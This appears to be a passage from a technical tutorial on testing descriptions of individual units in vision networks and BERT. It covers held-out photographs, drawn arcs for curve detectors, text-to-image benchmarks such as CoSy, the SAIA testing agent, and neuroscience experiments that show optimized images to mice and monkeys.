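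Calculating the correlation requires labels for the whole collection, which is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people label each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost about $600 per description. They reduce the cost by mainly showing people photographs likely to affect the correlation, which are those that activate the unit and also seem to match the description according to SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. They then weight each label to correct for this selection, as in the fifth step above. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

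Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 photographs show a lizard. At that error rate, one rater would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. If 1% of photographs contain a concept and two raters both say that a photograph shows it, the chance that they are right is still only

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31.$$

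The same difficulty arose in the study of 3b:379 with the many images where the unit was inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues deal with it by computing this probability for every photograph instead of taking a majority vote, and they use SigLIP's estimate in place of the fixed 1%.

They then scored five automatic methods for describing units, using 100 units from each of two networks. The best method averaged a correlation of 0.19, and the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Even allowing for rater errors, which lower these figures, a short description seems to capture little of what a unit does across a whole collection. The best method was the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. The methods that used large language models did no better than simpler ones, perhaps because they concentrate on the images that activate a unit most.

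The comparison isn't fully independent. Most of the descriptions came from the same validation photographs later used to test them, which the other 2025 paper advises against. The winning method also takes its labels from SigLIP, which helped choose the photographs and interpret the raters' answers. The method still led when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimate with the fixed 1%, although SigLIP had still helped choose the photographs.

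### Clocks and curves

A clean split and careful labels can't separate features that always appear together. If clocks are round in the first part of a collection, they will be round in the second part too, so the held-out photographs can't show whether a unit responds to clocks or to round shapes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the problems with top examples to their showing correlations instead of causes. Held-out photographs have the same limitation.

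Suppose the held-out part contains 200 clocks, 190 of them round. A clock detector and a curve detector would both respond to the round clocks, so labelling more of them doesn't help distinguish the two. A researcher can tell them apart using the ten square clocks and curves that aren't clocks, and so should list the rival hypotheses before sampling and search the held-out part for photographs like these.

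This works for clocks because photographs of other curves are easy to find. It works less well for a dog's snout and fur, because few photographs show one without the other. The husky output has a similar problem, since it also gives high scores to pictures with snow in the background. Photographs that show only a husky or only snow can separate the two, if the collection has enough of each kind.

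### A unit whose subject is missing from the photographs

Every collection of images has nine that activate a unit most, even if none of them shows what the unit learned to detect. Bykov and colleagues give the example of unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network, which was trained on a very large set of images and captions that its developers never released. The unit's visualization suggests *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no pictures related to the films, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most don't reveal the subject.

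Running the full procedure on ImageNet wouldn't have exposed the problem. The researcher would have formed a different hypothesis from the top photographs and might have confirmed it on held-out ones, since the unit presumably responds to something the top photographs share. Even someone who guessed *Star Wars* couldn't have computed the unit's recall, because there were no relevant photographs to count.

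If a unit's visualization activates it much more than the top photographs do, that isn't evidence that a subject is missing from the photographs. A missing subject should produce such a gap, but Borowski and colleagues also found a tenfold gap for ordinary hidden channels of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet itself.

The claim about unit 744 also needs a better test. Bykov and colleagues support it with a second method that describes the unit in text, and with top images from a second photo collection. A researcher could instead compare the unit's activations on stills from the *Star Wars* films with its activations on control stills from other science fiction. That would show whether the unit detects *Star Wars* or something broader, such as spaceships and robots.

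### The same unit on another dataset

Researchers also use top examples to study neurons in the language model BERT, with sentences instead of pictures. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four sources and, for several neurons in BERT's last layer, looked at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

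Any one of these lists would have been convincing on its own. Two annotators examined 25 neurons, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Directions chosen at random in the same layer produced patterns just as often (82%), so a clear theme among the top examples is not evidence that the network uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each source in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble each other, whatever the direction represents.

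Looking at the whole range of activations doesn't remove the dependence on the source. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each source's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four. By chance, it would happen for 1.7% within one source and almost never in all four. So some directions have a consistent meaning, but most patterns found in one source don't carry over to the others.

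More recent work on language models finds the same instability in the scores of descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to describe sparse-autoencoder features and a second to predict their activations from the descriptions. On one measure, the average score varied only from 0.66 to 0.69 between text collections. But on another measure, the ten best-explained features in each of two general collections of web text overlapped no more than chance would predict.

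Drawing a new random set of examples from the same collection also reshuffled the top ten on most measures. In the smaller of the two models, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in one score, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Anyone who runs the procedure above should therefore repeat it with a second draw before saying that one unit is easier to describe than another.

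A change between datasets isn't always an error. A feature that responds to ordinary prose but not to computer code may be specialized, as van der Ben and colleagues point out. Specialization is a less plausible explanation when both datasets consist of general web text.

These results come from language models, and Bolukbasi and colleagues leave others to look for the same illusion in images. The unit in CLIP shows that the choice of photographs can matter there too, but one unit is little evidence of how often it does. Until someone measures this for vision networks, a claim about a unit should include the collection it was tested on, as in "detects curves in ImageNet photographs", and a broader claim requires testing the unit on a second collection.

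### When a visualization finds what photographs miss

In experiments, people predicted a unit's strongest responses better from photographs than from visualizations, but the correct answers were also photographs of the same kind. A visualization is most useful when the image collection lacks the examples needed to form the right hypothesis about the unit, because activation maximization doesn't depend on that collection.

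Bykov and colleagues found a unit in DenseNet121, an ImageNet classifier, that detects Chinese characters, probably because some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks. They then trained the network further on chest X-rays, changing all its weights. The unit's new visualization still showed character-like patterns, and the unit's activation still separated pictures with Chinese text from the same pictures without it. A researcher with only the X-rays would probably never have seen this in the unit's top examples, since chest X-rays rarely contain Chinese text.

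A large enough collection of photographs can make the visualization unnecessary. Bykov and colleagues searched a million ImageNet training photographs for a similar group of units in ResNet18 and found pictures with Chinese watermarks among the top 15. For those units, the photographs and visualizations led to the same hypothesis.

Visualizations can also help researchers tell apart features that occur together. The visualization for 3b:379 shows a curve and no clock, so a researcher who has seen only clocks has a reason to look at other curved objects.

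## Testing a unit on images made without it

To test whether unit 3b:379 detects clocks or curves, a researcher using photographs has to find some of square clocks and some of curves that aren't clocks. The researcher can instead draw the images needed for the test, such as a plain arc at every angle.

### From a hypothesis to a set of images

1. Name the property and write down a prediction that could fail, such as "activation peaks when the arc has the orientation in the visualization and is near zero once the arc has turned by 90°".
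2. Draw or generate images that cover the property's whole range, and hold everything else constant.
3. Add near misses, which have only part of the property. For a curve, these include angles and straight edges.
4. Add controls, such as unrelated shapes in the same style.
5. Record the activation for every image and plot a tuning curve, on a scale set by the unit's responses to ordinary photographs.

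Differences in contrast are easy to overlook in the second step. A linear unit's activation doubles when the contrast doubles, so if the arc were slightly bolder at one angle, the unit would appear to prefer that angle. Lad and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of monkey neurons by giving every photograph the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field.

Almost any unit, even in an untrained network, will have a peak somewhere on its tuning curve, so the evidence is where the peak falls. If it were equally likely to fall anywhere in the full circle, it would land within 15° of the prediction one time in 12. Three units with unrelated peaks would all do so one time in 1,728. A unit's own visualization can't be used for this test, because the search has already fixed the peak.

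Drawings also allow combinations that rarely occur in photographs. Here are four pictures with invented activations:

| | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 80 | 10 |
| Plate | 75 | 8 |

Making the object round raises the activation by 68.5 on average, and making it a clock raises it by 3.5.

### Drawn curves and angles

The researchers who labelled photographs for 3b:379 also drew arcs that varied in orientation and radius. Some arcs raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. As the hypothesis predicted, the arcs that activated the unit most had about the same orientation and curvature as the visualization. Activation fell as the arcs rotated away from that orientation, but the unit responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the colour made little difference.

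Tightly bent arcs activated the unit over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did, because a tight arc contains more directions. An arc of length $s$ and radius $r$ turns through $s/r$ radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through 57° if its radius is 60 pixels and through 172° if its radius is 20. The width of a tuning curve therefore depends on the arc as well as the unit, and a report of the width should give the radius.

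Curve detectors also responded to some extent to straight edges at the right orientation, so the researchers tested whether the units respond to any shape that points the right way. They drew angles made of two straight lines. The response was weak when only one line followed the direction of the preferred curve, and strongest when the whole angle resembled that curve. They then rounded off the corner in steps, and the peak activation rose with each step towards a smooth arc. A unit that responded only to the directions of the two lines would not be expected to respond more strongly to the rounder shapes.

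The same plots showed that barely visible changes in an arc's orientation or curvature sometimes shifted a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A single drawing is therefore an unreliable test, and a researcher should draw many versions that differ only slightly and look at the overall trend.

The study also rotated photographs that activated one curve detector and recorded how all the curve detectors in the layer responded. As one detector's activation fell, another's rose, and together they covered every orientation. The photographs were chosen because they already activated the first detector strongly, which partly determines its result but not the rotations at which the other detectors' activations rise. The drawn arcs avoid this problem for every detector because they were not chosen by any detector's activation.

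### Frequency patterns and reused drawings

Some properties have no everyday name but are easy to generate in images. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* tested its units with images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. If the ratios include 1, such a set contains its own control, an image with the same frequency on both sides.

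The researchers used a second set of patterns to test a claim about how the network builds these detectors. An analysis of the weights had found two groups of units that feed into the detectors, and visualizations suggested that one group detected fine textures and the other coarse ones. But each visualization showed only one texture, and the group might have responded to that particular texture instead of its frequency. To check this, the researchers generated images with a single frequency throughout and rotated these too. Responses varied with frequency but little with orientation, and one group responded more to high frequencies and the other to low ones. The researchers built the patterns from waves at right angles to each other, so the texture changes somewhat as it turns. A slightly stronger response at one orientation could therefore come from the images instead of the units.

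Researchers can also reuse such images to test units discovered after the images were made. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting directions on arcs like those in the original study. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to arcs at orientations that no single neuron had covered.

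An autoencoder finds many directions, and if a researcher picks the few that respond most sharply to arcs, that choice partly explains their sharp tuning to those same arcs. One remedy is to choose the directions using arcs of one radius and report their tuning for other radii. Gorton shows only a subset of the new detectors and presents the work as a very early report.

The arcs should also cover all 360° of orientation. InceptionV1 has "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. A test limited to 45° on either side of the predicted angle could show one clean peak and miss the other.

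Gorton also reports that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 for a newer software library had an altered normalization layer, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Anyone who reuses old stimuli should therefore check that the network is the same.

### Drawings are not photographs either

A black arc on a plain background is as unlike a photograph as many visualizations are. Drawing the arc did not involve the unit's activation, so the test is not circular, but the network may process the arc differently from a curve in a photograph. An activation 24 standard deviations above the average shows that an arc can activate 3b:379 extremely strongly, but it provides little evidence about the weak and moderate activations that make up most of the unit's responses.

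Failure is ambiguous too. A unit that detects fur might ignore a crude drawing of fur, and the drawing would be at fault.

Unit 4a:406, in the layer after 3b:379's, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but drawn arcs at two other angles also activated it. Photographs showed that the unit was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explained the extra angles. The drawings had measured its responses correctly, but "curve" was the wrong property to vary. Wang and Ponce describe the same difficulty in neuroscience. Researchers usually describe neurons in the primary visual cortex as tuned to oriented contours, yet these neurons often respond more strongly to particular natural images. A single neuron elsewhere in the visual system may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

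Editing a photograph is a compromise between drawing an image and sampling one. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the object named in a unit's label from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to near zero. The generator sometimes failed to remove the object, or left visible artefacts that might have lowered the activation on their own. A natural control is to remove an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph.

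### Pictures generated from a description

Text-to-image models can produce something close to a photograph from a written hypothesis. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a benchmark for methods that describe units in words. A generator draws the description many times, and the network processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs. Two scores then compare the activations. Write $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the activations on the generated pictures and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for those on the controls. AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture wins:

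$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_i < b_j}{n\,m}.$$

The mean activation difference, or MAD, measures by how much:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\text{standard deviation of the } a_i}.$$

Suppose three generated pictures give activations of 5, 7 and 9, and four controls give 1, 2, 3 and 6. The generated picture has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. The means are 7 and 3, and the controls have a standard deviation of 2.16, so the MAD is (7 − 3)/2.16 = 1.85. If the generated pictures had given 50, 70 and 90, the AUC would have risen only to 1, while the MAD would have risen to about 31.

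Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units, whose correct descriptions are the class names. They used 50 units from each of four ImageNet classifiers:

| Description | AUC, range over four networks | MAD, range over four networks |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own class | 0.98 to 0.99 | 6.46 to 13.12 |
| A class chosen at random | 0.44 to 0.49 | −0.19 to 0.09 |

The control set contains only real photographs, so a unit that responded to the glossy look of generated images would score above chance with any description. The images of randomly chosen classes in the second row came from the same generator and scored no better than chance, which rules out that explanation for output units. For a hidden unit, a researcher can guard against it by adding generated pictures of unrelated things to the controls.

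Kopf and colleagues also compared generated pictures with photographs of the same class. The generated pictures activated the class unit slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. This match is much closer than feature visualizations achieve, though named object classes are probably the easiest case for a generator.

Descriptions of other properties are harder to test. One method in the benchmark, MILAN, tended to produce descriptions such as "white areas" and scored close to chance. Kopf and colleagues think much of the low score came from the image generator, which draws such abstract phrases badly. A low score can therefore result from a wrong description or from bad pictures. Someone who doesn't know the activations should check the pictures first and discard any that don't match the prompt.

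A test on new images can still favour a description method if it uses the score that method was built to raise. INVERT selects descriptions by AUC on labelled images, so AUC is not a neutral measure for comparing it with other methods. For a layer of ResNet50, on images new to both methods, INVERT narrowly beat CLIP-Dissect on AUC (0.96 against 0.95) but lost on MAD (4.62 against 4.98).

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a simpler score, the share of generated images that strongly activate the unit. That share means little without a comparison, because a unit that responds strongly to 60% of all images would score around 60% with any description.

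For 3b:379, drawn arcs are still a better test than generated pictures. Lad and colleagues found that language models often described the right feature but not its position, size or orientation. A short drawing program sets all three exactly.

### Agents that design the tests

A language model can also propose the hypotheses and choose the images. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built such a system, SAIA, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. It looks for attributes that raise a model's score for an object, such as a classroom background for "teacher". The agent can run images through the model being tested, retrieve the photographs with the highest scores, generate new pictures and edit existing ones.

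When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for 10 pictures that should score high and 10 that should score low. Both sets show the same object, but only the first has the suspected attribute. If the scores don't separate the two sets clearly enough, SAIA studies the failures and starts another round. For example, it first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings, then noticed that the highest scores came from pictures of children interacting with the bear. SAIA may take up to 10 rounds but usually stops after two to four.

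Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known answers. Each model combined an object detector with a second network that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing, so a "bird detector" might give higher scores to birds on beaches. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the conclusions of agents without the self-check, and predictions generally improved from round to round. A language model given the correct answer chose SAIA's description over each rival's about 60% of the time.

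Ten further models relied on two attributes, and here the agent's search strategy mattered:

| The model responds fully to | SAIA found both attributes | An agent without the self-check found both |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden benches on beaches, and similar pairs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Benches that are wooden or on beaches, and similar pairs | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The second kind of model resembles a polysemantic unit. An agent that finds one sufficient cause gets the high scores it predicted, so it has little reason to keep looking. Li and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to explore other branches after its first success.

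The agent's tools can also fail. When Li and colleagues replaced half the prompts with blank ones, so that the generator produced unrelated images, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. A subtler problem affected tests of a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. The generator almost always produced a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie", which made it harder to tell whether the detector responded to the tie alone or also depended on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the right answer but needed more rounds.

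Li and colleagues also checked five findings about widely used models on real photographs. The table gives the average score with the suspected attribute and without it:

| Object | Model | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
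| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The direction of the effect was the same in all five cases, but its size changed. For wine glasses the difference shrank from 0.06 to 0.01, and for bikers it grew from 0.03 to 0.15. Generated pictures were therefore a good guide to whether an attribute mattered, but a poor one to how much it mattered. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, since real streets with and without crosswalks differ in many other ways.

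### When revising the prompt makes the test circular again

Suppose a researcher asks for a picture of "a curved edge", sees a low activation, and tries "a curved metal edge", then "a curved metal edge with fine notches", until the unit responds strongly. The researcher has used the unit's activation to select the final picture, even though no gradient was involved, so a high activation for that picture is no more surprising than one for a feature visualization.

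The reason for revising a picture matters more than the number of revisions. If someone who can't see the activations rejects a picture because it shows no curve, the unit has had no influence on the choice. But a researcher who rejects it because the unit stayed inactive has dropped a failed prediction from the record.

Repeated attempts also give luck more chances. Suppose a wrong description has a 10% chance of passing a check with 20 pictures. If an agent writes a new wrong description after each failure and may try ten times, the chance that at least one passes is

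$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65.$$

The check that ended the search therefore can't also be the final test. Revising a description, as SAIA does, is a legitimate way to form a hypothesis, and SAIA's success on the artificial models is credible because Li and colleagues knew the correct answers. For an ordinary unit, a researcher has to stop revising the description and then test it on new images, and should report every result from that final test.

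A revised description may score too well on new pictures if they come from the generator used to revise it. LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, revises a unit's labels to raise the unit's activation on pictures from a generator called SDXL, and the CoSy benchmark also scored the labels on SDXL pictures. When the researchers ran the search with a different generator, FLUX, the benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of rival methods. The two versions did about equally well on a measure that used only photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the choice of generator matters only when the evaluation uses the same one. Some of the original score therefore came from labels that suited SDXL's style, so anyone who tests a revised description should use a second generator or real photographs.

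### Testing an optimized image on a second system

An optimized image can be a fair test of a system that took no part in the optimization. Suppose a researcher has a model $\hat f$ that predicts a neuron's response $f$, with an error $e$ that depends on the image:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x).$$

A model's prediction of a neuron's response equals the actual response plus the model's error. A search for images that raise the prediction may therefore raise the neuron's response, or it may find images for which the model is badly wrong.

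| Image | Neuron's response | Model's error | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| B | 3 | +9 | 12 |

The search returns image B. Testing B on the model gives 12 again, which the researcher already knew. Testing B on the neuron gives 3, which exposes the model's error. A high response from the neuron would have been evidence that the model had captured what drives the neuron.

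In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used a second system to study tolerance instead of peak response. They started from an optimized image for a class unit in ResNet50, then searched for images that differed from it as much as possible while keeping the unit active. In a version of ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the new images lowered activation by only 34% on average. That figure measures the same unit the search was trying to keep active, so it doesn't show whether anyone else could recognize the class. To test this, they showed the images to other networks and to 25 people, who chose among 12 classes.

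How recognizable the images were depended on where in the network the search measured the difference. When it used deeper layers, images became harder to recognize for the adversarially trained network and easier for an ordinary one, which reduced the adversarially trained network's advantage. A test on the original unit could not have revealed this, because every image had to keep that unit active.

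The same approach could work for hidden units that have counterparts in other networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, each about 30% of the way through its network. A researcher could match two such units by their responses to generated patterns, then measure how strongly one responds to the other's visualization. A strong response would suggest that the visualization contains more than a quirk of the network it came from, though networks trained on the same photographs may share quirks.

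### Optimized images shown to animals

Neuroscientists run this test because they can't compute a gradient through a brain. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (Walker, Sinz and Cobos, 2019) reports an experiment on the primary visual cortex of mice. The researchers recorded neurons while the mice viewed images for half a second each. They then trained a network to predict the responses, using three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each neuron. Finally, they used the network to optimize an image for each neuron and showed it to the mouse.

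*Inception in visual cortex*, an earlier report of the work, found that the images drove their target neurons significantly better than the best images from linear models. They also had more complex shapes than Gabor filters, the small patches of parallel stripes that textbooks describe as this area's preferred images. Both images in the comparison came from a search on a model, so neither had the advantage that the optimized image had over a single photograph in the TRIBE v2 study. The network's images could have done worse, because the network might have fitted the recorded responses well but mispredicted the unusual images that the search produced.

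*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* extends the method to measuring tolerance. The researchers trained models on neurons' responses to 5,100 natural images, used the models to synthesize images that should reveal which changes a neuron tolerates, and showed these images to the same neurons. Measurements of tolerance on a network's own optimized images, like those of Cadena and colleagues, lack this last step.

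Pouya Bashivan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019 on V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes the data, which came from three macaques. The first image set was 640 grey pictures of objects on random backgrounds. The researchers modeled each recording site using the activations of AlexNet, then synthesized new patterns, some of them meant to make one site fire as much as possible. The animals saw each image at least 31 times, so chance variation in firing largely averaged out. The patterns made the targeted sites fire more than the natural-looking pictures had.

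Unlike the other two, the third well-known experiment of that year, by Carlos Ponce and colleagues, used no model of the neuron. As Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe in *XDream*, a generator network produced images, a monkey's neuron responded to them, and a genetic algorithm combined and altered the most successful ones to make the next batch. The method created strong stimuli for neurons in the macaque visual cortex. Its great advantage is that errors in a model of the neuron cannot mislead the search. Tausani and colleagues point out that model-based methods are limited by how well the model matches the neuron.

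When researchers use a neuron's own responses to select the images they report as exciting it, they are doing activation maximization on the neuron itself. Because firing is noisy, they have to show the final image again to get an unbiased response, and even then the response only confirms that the search found an image that excites the neuron. To learn whether the neuron detects whatever the image seems to show, they need to test it with other images of the same thing.

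### Replacing the image with words

In a 2026 study, Lad and colleagues tested a different link. They used the same model of each neuron to choose the original photographs and score the new pictures, but a written description was the intermediate step between the photographs and the pictures.

The description breaks one part of the circle, because the model did not choose what the generator drew from it. The model did guide the adjustment of each picture's position, size and angle, and the figures count each neuron's best adjusted picture. Lad and colleagues gave random photographs the same adjustment to measure its effect:

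| Area and direction | Criterion | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% of neurons | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Below the 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The adjustment alone therefore can't explain the high scores, and the descriptions captured much of what drives the model neurons. The last row is weaker evidence, because random photographs passed for almost a quarter of the neurons.

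Another analysis bears on whether the descriptions were specific to each neuron. Lad and colleagues used the population's responses to each neuron's best photographs to measure how similar the neurons were, then did the same with the generated pictures. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. If the pictures generated from the descriptions had excited all neurons alike, the two sets would have correlated little.

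The error $e(x)$ remains, however. If the model wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, it will pick photographs of eyes, the description will mention eyes, and the new pictures of eyes will score high. The results will be consistent at every step, even though the neuron may not respond to eyes.

| Experiment | What selected or shaped the images | What responded in the test | Main question left open by the search |
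|---|---|---|---|
| Ponce and colleagues | The neuron | The same neuron | Whether the search can find strong images |
| Walker and colleagues | A model of the neuron | The neuron | Whether the model is right about those images |
| Lad and colleagues | A description of the model's favourite photographs | The same model | Whether words preserve what drives the model |

Lad and colleagues call direct tests in animals an essential next step. They also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the network inside the V4 model all learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, the source of the photographs. These systems may agree because they learned similar features from that data, even if the neurons respond to different ones. Shared training can't explain the whole result, because random photographs rarely score high in the same V4 model, but it could make the descriptions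 look more accurate than they would be for other kinds of image.

The models also cover only some of the recorded neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the source of the recordings, reports 394 neurons in V4 and a model that predicted 205 of them well enough to keep. Generated pictures drove 197 of those 205 above the 95th percentile. That is half of all the neurons recorded, since 8 failed the test and the remaining 189 were not tested.
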